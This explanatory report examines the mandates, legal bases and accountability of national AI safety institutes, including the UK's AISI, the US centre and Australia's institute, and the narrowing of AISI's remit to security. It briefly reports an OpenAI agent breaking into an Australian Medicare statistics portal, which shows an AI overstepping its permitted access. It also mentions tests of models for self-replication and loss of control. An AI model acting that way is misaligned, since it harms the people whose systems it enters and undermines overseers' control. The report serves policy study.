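# The Mandates of National AI Safety Institutes: Technical Evaluation and Public Accountability

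## What national AI safety institutes are and what accountability means

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. Institute staff examine private companies' products, largely with the companies' consent, and report to ministers who have few other ways to assess them. It is harder to say how far an institute answers, or should answer, to parliaments and the public than to say what it does, partly because it usually has no power to permit or forbid anything.

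### Frontier models and the gap in government knowledge

The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry without a separate program for each job. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The frontier therefore moves with each new generation of models, and anyone monitoring it has to keep testing. The signatories were concerned because nobody fully understood what such models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict, and they were especially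 worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Governments were poorly equipped to find out for themselves. In June 2023 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. This figure comes from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which later grew into the British institute. The Taskforce also argued for tests by a neutral third party, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

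The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document that ministers presented to Parliament, makes the case for the institute at more length. Ministers argued that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. Developers had no common standard of quality, and governments understood the technology too poorly to write sensible rules for it. Tests that touch on national security also call for secret knowledge that only states hold. Only this last reason strictly requires a state body, since a well-funded university or charity could in principle have done the rest. It is also the hardest to reconcile with openness, because an institute cannot publish a test that rests on classified material.

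### From a London taskforce to an international network

In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The government gave the taskforce £100 million and, in June, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. Hogarth came from outside the civil service and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says the taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with the same "agility and delegated authority". On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

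On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to test frontier models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. As Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), AISI took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department remained responsible for finding new uses of AI in the public sector and strengthening British capabilities. This only partly separated testing AI from promoting its use, because according to the founding document, AISI was still expected to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in the country.

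On 1 November, a day before the British launch, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first tasks, listed by the law firm Akin Gump in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), included standards for testing models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content and the reduction of algorithmic discrimination. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Japan set up an institute in February 2024.

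At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed the text published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, treats it as the founding act of an international network of institutes. The accompanying leaders' declaration, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supported the creation of safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies", so from the outset a member of the network did not have to resemble AISI.

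The network dates from November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that the UK became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety". In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on how to run evaluations. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list omits Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul statement, and includes Kenya, which did not.

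### A definition and its edges

Araujo and colleagues examined what the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the "first wave," had in common. All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers. An institute's mandate is the set of tasks, subjects and limits its creator gives it. All three mandates concerned the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general.

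One definition of the institutes centres on technical evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. It also includes three related functions. Research is mainly empirical work on how to test models and make them safer. Standards are the guidelines and protocols that help companies and other governments put those methods into practice. Cooperation is the institutes' work as a go-between, through summits, bilateral agreements and efforts to establish what scientists agree on. The definition describes the institutes' shared design better than what they did in practice. By October 2024, only AISI had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

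Araujo and colleagues regard the institutes' lack of powers as a strength. An agency that allocates budgets or welfare needs elaborate procedures, they reason, because people must be able to see that it acts fairly. A small technical body that makes no such decisions can do without most of those procedures, move quickly and stay out of political fights. This assumes that a body that cannot compel anyone has little to answer for, which is open to doubt. The UK government wanted AISI's evaluations to serve as an early warning system, and an institute that gives no warning, or warns only ministers, can do harm even though it has forbidden nothing.

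The EU's representative, the AI Office, fits the definition worst of the network's current members. The office is the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, so it enforces a law. The think tank CFG concluded from this, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, that the office was not an AI safety institute. It said the Commission had given the office that role after the fact, and that a body that enforces rules might find it harder to win the trust of the companies it tests. Araujo and colleagues were milder, describing the office as distinct from the first wave of institutes but from the same period. They also hesitated over France, where the government gave innovation more weight, and over Singapore, which had converted an existing research centre.

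CAISSI is still a technical body in the Commerce Department with no power over companies. But according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If these reports are accurate, CAISSI still meets the letter of the 2024 definition but has lost much of the distance from politics that was seen as the benefit of having no powers.

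An AI safety institute is easy to confuse with a regulator, which has legal power to require information or conduct and to impose consequences. ABC News offers the American car-safety agency as a comparison. That agency crash-tests vehicles with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. AISI can do something like the crash tests, but the similarity ends there. Under its founding document, it cannot declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions.

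Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write common rules through a slow process involving many interests. Institutes can contribute tests and expertise without being responsible for the resulting standards, although the distinction is less clear in the United States, where CAISI belongs to a standards agency. Researchers in university laboratories largely choose their own questions and are not expected to provide answers to a minister.

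Private evaluators do the work most similar to that of the state institutes. ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation, had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Frontier AI Taskforce took it on as a partner in September 2023, and the network wrote its 2026 guidance for evaluators of this sort. Private evaluators and state institutes need many of the same skills. But a private evaluator answers to its board, its funders and the companies that give it access, whereas a state institute spends public money in the public's name, so somebody should be able to ask what that spending achieved.

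### What it means to hold an institute to account

The British institute's founding document promised "publicly accountable evaluations", which could mean many things. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, had complained years earlier that "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which we praise in officials who behave openly and responsibly. The mechanism is more useful for comparing institutes because one can check whether it exists.

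For an institute, the actor is the organisation or its director, and the forum might be a parliamentary committee or a national audit office. The account passes through three stages: informing, debating and judging. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, informed a House of Lords committee about the transition by writing to its chair on the day AISI opened, in a letter headed *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). Informing becomes accountability if the committee can press the minister on her answer and its verdict may have consequences.

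Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information, but he prefers the softer word "consequences". Ombudsmen often obtain redress without the power to punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career. Consequences can also be indirect, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament presses the minister, who then presses the agency. The British taskforce was part of a similar chain of accountability from the start. The department's top civil servant answered for its spending, and ministers, not Hogarth, were accountable to Parliament for it.

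Public bodies are usually accountable to several forums at once. Bovens distinguishes political forums (ministers, parliaments, voters), courts, administrative forums such as auditors, professional peers, and interest groups or citizens. These forums apply different tests, so fellow scientists may admire an evaluation for its method while a member of parliament cannot tell from it whether the model is dangerous or whether the money was well spent. Bovens considers interest groups and citizens' panels the weakest forums because they often have no means of passing judgement or imposing sanctions.

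It also matters who answers to whom. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce described government testing as a crucial step towards "meaningful accountability" of frontier AI companies. In that relationship, the company is the actor and the institute helps supply the forum with facts. A government can make progress on holding companies accountable while neglecting the accountability of the institute itself.

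A hypothetical institute can show how accountability differs from transparency, independence and public engagement. The institute posts all its test results online the same evening, so it is transparent, whether or not anyone can act on the information. But the minister's office picks the models and edits the conclusions, so the institute lacks independence, which is the freedom to reach and report findings without direction from ministers or companies. There is also no public engagement, since it has never sought views from outside government and industry. When its tests miss a serious flaw, newspapers notice because the results are online. The institute is still unaccountable, because no committee, auditor or court can oblige the director or the minister to explain the miss, and nobody faces any consequences.

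Fixing one of these defects would not fix the others. If the minister stopped editing, the institute would gain independence but still not have to explain itself to anyone. A citizens' panel on what to test would involve the public beforehand, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an institute has already done. The minister's editing is control, which steers conduct in advance and need not involve any explanation to a forum. An institute can therefore be free to reach its findings and still have to defend them later. Independence and accountability do conflict somewhat because, as Bovens observes, people who expect to face a forum adjust their conduct to the verdict they foresee. That is welcome when it makes testers more careful, but much less so when it makes them cautious about findings that a minister or a committee would dislike.

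## Who sets an institute's mandate and in what legal form

An institute's mandate is the natural standard for a parliamentary committee to use when judging the answers of the institute's head. Who can change the mandate depends on its legal form. Ministers can revise a policy paper on their own, but they need the legislature's consent to alter an institute with a statutory footing, meaning that an act establishes it or defines its tasks or powers. Most governments have used a policy paper or something less formal, which has made their institutes quick to set up and easy to reorganise.

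### Units inside a ministry

In Britain, ministers set out AISI's mandate in its 2023 founding document. They never asked Parliament to enact it, so AISI began as part of a government department, with no separate legal existence. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to legislate to make it an arm's-length body, which would have given it some distance from ministers. AISI was still a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, when the new government of Andy Burnham decided to close the department.

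*Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a former ministerial adviser took DSIT's closure as a sign that the government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding. If so, AISI lost its parent department for reasons that had little to do with AISI. The House of Lords responded with an urgent question, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes an administration under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. Peers could ask what would happen to the institute, but they had no statutory provision to defend because no act had established it.

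AISI's new position emerged piecemeal. In September the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, announced the institute's new vice-chair jointly with Burnham himself and the minister Kanishka Narayan (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the department that ministers had decided to close. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, whose office published the letter the next day. These developments suggest a shift towards the centre of government, but none is a formal statement of who now hosts the institute.

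Australia chose the same form two years after Britain. The submissions to ministers in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law, show how little formal process it requires. Officials drafted a plan in November 2025 and asked Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, to "note" it. His two options were "Noted" and "Please discuss". The government announced the institute on 25 November. By February 2026 officials had decided that it would be a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, with four teams and a start date in April.

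The February submission also contains the fullest statement of the Australian institute's tasks. The institute was to monitor and analyse AI capabilities, risks and real-world effects, partly through technical evaluations. It was to pass evidence to agencies and regulators and track whether they acted on it. It was also to work with experts and other governments on how to develop and govern advanced AI safely. It would have no compliance or enforcement role and no statutory powers, and it would not run an advisory service for the public. A separate body, the National AI Centre, would pass its findings on to businesses and citizens. The national AI plan, in the chapter reproduced in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promises regulators "independent advice" from the institute. As a departmental branch, the institute can give frank advice, but nothing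 in its legal position guarantees that it will.

This remit had been in operation for only a few months when, on 18 June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the Australian health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the institute would carry out the independent safety assessments and that the regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks of its models.

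The November plan would change the position of Australia's AI Safety Institute more than its daily work. The institute already listed testing new models among its goals and worked with frontier companies under memorandums of understanding. Under the plan, its assessments would inform penalties imposed by another body. The government had announced the plan but not yet legislated for it, and had not said whether the new law would name the institute or merely rely on it.

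### A centre inside a standards agency

The American centre, CAISI, has no statutory protection of its own, although its host, NIST, was created by statute. The Commerce Department set the centre up by its own decision under President Biden and changed its priorities in the same way under President Trump. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer of 2026, lists what the centre was then supposed to do: manage voluntary testing agreements with frontier companies, evaluate foreign models and, in theory, coordinate federal agencies on AI risks. No act of Congress assigns it any of these tasks, and no one in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to heed the results.

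Congress funds the centre, which gives Congress some control over it, but an appropriation is a weak mandate. It confirms that the centre exists this year and leaves the Commerce Department to decide its purpose. The host department also matters. Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth, and some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, State or War because that mission could conflict with safety. Transformer expected no such move soon.

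### Bodies with a place in statute

South Korea has gone furthest towards putting an institute of the usual kind into law. Its AI Basic Act, which passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, has an article on an AI safety research institute. The article lists the institute's tasks as analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation criteria and methods, researching safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. A presidential decree can add to the list. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.

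The Korean article, however, provides only that the science minister "may" operate the institute. Ministers cannot delete its tasks from the act without the National Assembly, but the act does not oblige them to keep the institute running or to staff it well. The same ministry enforces the act's duties on AI companies, so the institute supplies expertise to a regulator but is not a regulator itself.

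In the European Union the sequence was similar, but the resulting mandate is stronger. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside its directorate-general for digital policy. Later that year, the European Parliament and the member states adopted the EU AI Act, which gives the Commission the power over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission can reorganize the office's units and replace its head, but it cannot give up supervising the models unless the Parliament and the member states amend the Act.

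### Hosted and distributed bodies

Several governments have housed their institute in an existing organisation instead of creating a new one. Japan's institute sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry, and takes its direction from a council of ministries and agencies led by the Cabinet Office. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute in May 2024. Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, belongs to the federal industry department, but its research is divided between the National Research Council and CIFAR, a non-profit that funds scientists.

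In January 2025 France set up INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, as a federation with no legal personality. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. India announced its institute the same month with a hub-and-spoke structure, in which the electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission is the hub and universities and other research bodies do much of the work.

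These arrangements save time and use people who already know how to test software, but they make it less clear who wrote the mandate. Each French partner has its own founding text, budget and superior, and their joint work depends on an agreement that the government can revise. A French member of parliament can question the cybersecurity agency about its share of the testing and Inria about its research, and still not find one official who must explain why nobody tested a particular model. Singapore's arrangement has a different problem, because a university centre owes its sponsor results but normally expects to choose its own research questions.

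### China's association as a hard case

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a borderline case of an AI safety institute. Its founders present it abroad as China's counterpart to the national institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

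Some members of the Chinese association evaluate advanced models, and several depend on the state, so the association is to some extent both "government-backed" and "technical". An institute can be a federation, as France's INESIA is, but the French government announced INESIA as a national body and named the offices that steer it. The Chinese association has mainly served as a forum and as a voice in international discussions, and no published law or ministerial decision assigns it to test frontier models for the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, runs the compulsory registration of public generative AI services, which includes safety assessment, and does not need the association for that.

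The Chinese association is better described as a representative of Chinese institutes than as an institute itself. The distinction matters in practice because people can ask whether an institute carried out the tasks its government assigned, while an association whose members largely define its role answers first to those members.

The entries below for the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States include changes up to November 2026. The other entries give each body's founding decision or statute.

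| Country | Host | Legal basis | Stated tasks | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science and technology department until the 2026 decision to close it; Cabinet Office announced the September appointment | Ministerial policy paper, 2023 | Evaluate advanced AI, conduct safety research, share information | None |
| Australia | Branch of the industry and science department | Cabinet decision and ministerial submissions, 2025–26 | Monitor and test AI, advise agencies and regulators, engage internationally; planned role in mandatory safety assessments | None; a planned regulator would hold them |
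| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Departmental decision; three texts in Congress would codify it | Test US and foreign models, manage voluntary agreements, support standards | None |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Analyse risks, develop evaluation methods, research safety policy and technology | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the act |
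| European Union | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024, and EU AI Act | Supervise general-purpose models, develop evaluation methods, support the Act's application | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | Develop evaluation methods and guidance, coordinate ministries | None |
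| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | Research testing, safe model design and assurance | None |
| Canada | Federal industry department, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government decision, 2024 | Fund and conduct safety research, cooperate internationally | None |
| France | Federation of four public bodies | Government decision, 2025; no legal personality | Analyse security risks, evaluate models, support regulation | None of its own |
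| India | IndiaAI Mission and partner institutions | Government programme, 2025 | Research safety and develop tools suited to Indian conditions | None |
| China (borderline) | Coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Association of its members, 2025 | Convene experts and represent China abroad | None |

### Three attempts to write the American centre into law

Lawmakers have argued most concretely about a statutory basis in the United States. Three texts from 2026 would give the centre one. Each uses a different name for the centre, and none uses the name that the administration adopted in the autumn.

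The oldest bill is the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced on 26 February. It would have the director of NIST establish the centre within 90 days to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The centre would have seventeen functions. Some are familiar work for an institute, such as supporting red-teaming (having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) and examining safeguards against help with chemical or biological weapons. Others are far from an institute's usual work, such as examining the semiconductor supply chain, listing occupations in which the country should train more people, and looking into using AI against fraud.

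Under the Senate bill, the centre would examine only public material and material that companies chose to provide. If a company declared its material confidential, the centre could not share it with anyone else, including other agencies. The bill adds no enforcement authority. It requires the director to consult a consortium of companies, academics, government laboratories and civil society groups at least quarterly, and to report to two congressional committees every year on what the consortium's members have contributed. The report would not necessarily include the centre's findings. The bill sets no expiry date for the centre. It went to the Senate's Commerce Committee on introduction.

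Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a tighter bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would place the centre in NIST and focus it on risks to national and economic security. The centre's director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, run classified and unclassified tests, and assess frontier systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", as defined in existing law. The director would also examine whether developers were adopting voluntary standards and what hindered adoption.

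The bill gives the centre no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. Information from a company would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. An official who learned of a dangerous flaw through a voluntary test could therefore warn colleagues, but a regulator would have to establish the facts in another way before acting on them. The clause is presumably meant to persuade companies to cooperate, but this restriction is a serious drawback.

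The Commerce Secretary would report to Congress each year on the centre's budget, its consultations, the goals and metrics by which to judge it, staff shortages, and new capabilities that bear on national security. The Secretary would be allowed, but not required, to commission a study on moving the centre out of NIST or giving it more authority. The section would lapse five years after enactment.

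The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte offered and then withdrew amendments to raise the centre's funding and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire under special pay rules. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed, but said the figure should be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the full House.

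Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a far more ambitious discussion draft on 4 June, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would set up the centre under the Commerce Secretary but outside NIST, and would give it work that comes close to regulation. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and submit to audits by "independent verification organizations". The centre would license these auditors, set their conflict-of-interest rules, read their reports, refer possible violations to the Attorney General and revoke the licences of auditors who broke the rules. It would also receive confidential reports of serious safety incidents. Courts could impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

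The draft would require the centre to publish periodic, redacted summaries of audit findings, in addition to an annual report to Congress. Its provisions on the centre would expire after three years. Developers would need a licensed auditor but, as Transformer points out, would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. This provision was unrelated to the centre, but the draft's prospects depended on it. A safety group complained that the draft offered too little against "dangers of advanced AI" in exchange, and Transformer judged that the override left it almost no chance in the current Congress. In the summer it was still not a formal bill, and its sponsors were trying to pass pieces of it separately. Senators Amy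 Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were meanwhile negotiating another bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

None of the three texts is known to have gone further than the June committee vote. All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

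### Whether a statute protects a mandate

Supporters of putting an institute's mandate into law argue that a government that can set the mandate without the legislature can also change or revoke it that way. They add that some governments will want to, because an institute's findings can embarrass a minister or inconvenience a favoured company. A legislature acts more slowly and in public, so a mandate that only it can change should outlast a minister who dislikes it. That stability should also help the institute recruit. Transformer makes roughly this case for CAISSI, arguing that a law would "at least help insulate" it from political influence.

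Recent American history supports the first half of the argument, since none of the following events required a change in the law. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's technical work also seems to have had little influence on officials' decision about whether to restrict Anthropic's most capable models.

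A law might not have prevented it. If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been in force that spring, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the director, who would have had no fixed term or special protection against dismissal. The centre would have needed a process for making agreements with companies, but it would not have had to list them on its website. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, so the administration could have pressed the director not to. The law would have made a clear difference only by entitling the director to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the President's office convenes, and the other participants would not have been obliged to take the director's advice.

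The bill would protect the centre's existence and list of tasks much better than it would protect how the centre carries them out. Even its existence would depend on funding, since Congress authorises spending in one law and provides it in another. The expiry dates weaken the protection further, because a centre whose statute has lapsed would need a new vote or a minister willing to carry on without one, whereas an office based on a departmental decision continues until somebody stops it.

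Britain's AISI has no more statutory protection than CAISSI, yet by Transformer's account it has more influence within its government, and OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in models for which they credited CAISSI with none. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the Prime Minister on AI. Legal form therefore explains little of the difference between the two institutes in 2026, which owed much more to budgets, people and political favour. Supporters of codification can fairly reply that a government can withdraw its favour. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, already described AISI in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

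The main objection to codification is that law changes too slowly to keep up with frontier models, which change from month to month. A test that matters this year may be useless next year. If an act names the systems an institute should examine and the dangers it should look for, staff may keep working through that list after the dangers have changed. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. If a developer found a way to reach the same capabilities with less computation, its model would fall outside the definition until Congress changed the number.

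Australia's experience seems to support the objection. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) announced the institute, Ayres, the minister responsible, wanted it to assess risks "dynamically over time". Within a year the government had announced a much weightier role for it, with no founding statute to amend first. But while ministers can give a branch of their own department new work without a statute, they need one to make a company submit to that work or pay a penalty, which is why the November plan depends on a new act.

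A law can set an institute's mandate and still allow parts of it to be changed without new legislation. The EU AI Act uses a computing threshold that the Commission can amend through delegated acts, a quicker procedure than ordinary legislation in which the Parliament and the member states can still object. In South Korea, a presidential decree can add tasks. The AI Security and Innovation Act leaves the definition of a "covered frontier system" to the centre's director, who must publish one within 180 days and can update it later. It also lets the director take any other action needed for the centre's activities.

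However, this flexibility gives part of the mandate back to the executive. The power to widen the definition when a new danger appears also lets a director narrow it when a minister finds the tests awkward, and under the House bill the minister chooses the director. The case for statute is therefore strongest for duties that stay relevant as models change, such as reporting to the legislature every year and publishing evaluations or giving reasons for withholding them. The House bill includes the yearly report but leaves publication to the director's discretion.

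## Which harms the mandate covers

The British and American governments have changed which harms their institutes look for without changing the institutes' legal form. Each time, they marked the change publicly with a new name. People have since disagreed, most sharply in Britain, about whether a government institute should examine only threats to national security or also AI's effects on people's work, rights and wellbeing.

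### Security risks and societal harms

In this debate, the security risks are cyber attacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. Societal harms mostly come from AI in ordinary use. For example, a recruitment program may mark down applicants from one ethnic group, false news may become cheaper to produce, clerks may lose their jobs, and a lonely teenager may come to depend on a chatbot.

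The words "safety" and "security" fit this division badly. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that English speakers use "safety" for preventing harm in general and "security" when they fear an attacker. Loss of control needs no attacker, so by this usage it is a safety problem, yet the British government kept it on the list when it replaced "safety" with "security". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both bias and loss of control as malfunctions.

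Several harms are both security and human rights matters. The British government counts fraud and child sexual abuse as security matters, although the victims are private individuals. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, treats sexualised deepfakes of women and girls as a human rights harm. When such a deepfake depicts a child, it also falls under what the government counts as security.

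Persuasion is the clearest overlap between misuse and societal impacts. The UK government's founding document for AISI lists "human persuasion" and large-scale disinformation under misuse by malicious actors, and "manipulation and persuasion" under societal impacts. A tester could run one experiment for both, measuring how much people's opinions change after a conversation with a model. Whether the result is a security finding depends on who later uses the model, such as a hostile state or a company selling a product, and the tester cannot know that in advance.

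### What changed at AISI in 2025

The founding document gave AISI four subjects for its early evaluations: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts covered privacy, psychological effects, biased output, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision to Parliament twice. In a written statement to both Houses, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) maintained that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote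 that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and that the change brought it into line with what the public expected of such a body. The letter reads more like an instruction than the statement, which describes what the institute had already been doing.

Kyle's account of the past is half right. The founding list of priorities never mentioned freedom of speech, but it did name bias and discrimination, and ministers had given techniques for finding bias in training data as an example of the research AISI might do. The list does not establish what AISI's staff actually worked on. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that its focus "from the start has been on security". The AI Safety Institute also stressed the gravest risks in a post on its first anniversary, three months before the change.

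A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a third explanation of the name. He warned members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his information was second-hand (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). As he understood it, AI "increasingly had national security implications", the institute was concentrating more of its work on them, and the name probably also helped it attract certain kinds of talent. Narayan's account thus differed from Kyle's, in which the new name described work the institute was already doing, because it suggested that the work was changing too.

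Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office and told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He also said AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

Much of the societal research nevertheless survived. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) still listed among its research areas "Human Influence", the use of AI to sway people's views and reduce their autonomy, and "Societal Resilience", how society copes as critical sectors adopt AI. In May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes work on resilience as well as dangerous capabilities. The subjects ministers clearly removed were bias and discrimination, and even there AISI may have lost more planned work than work in progress.

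The wording of the mission changed less than the name. In November 2024, AISI's mission was to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". On its current government web page, *AI Security Institute*, the mission is to provide "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The new wording replaces "safety" with "risks", which is if anything a broader term than "security".

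Ministers also promised "publicly accountable evaluations" in 2023, but AISI's current description of itself contains nothing similar. There is little evidence that the change of name caused this. The phrase appears in neither Kyle's statement nor his letter, and it was already missing from the mission sentence of November 2024. Its loss also makes little practical difference, because it did not specify a forum that could question AISI or judge its answers.

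The vagueness of the new remit matters more for accountability. If a committee asks why AISI has not tested a model for racial bias, a minister can reply that the institute does not focus on this, and can defend its work on persuasion by saying that nothing forbids it. Committee members would struggle to use a phrase like "doesn't centre on" to show that the institute had neglected its job.

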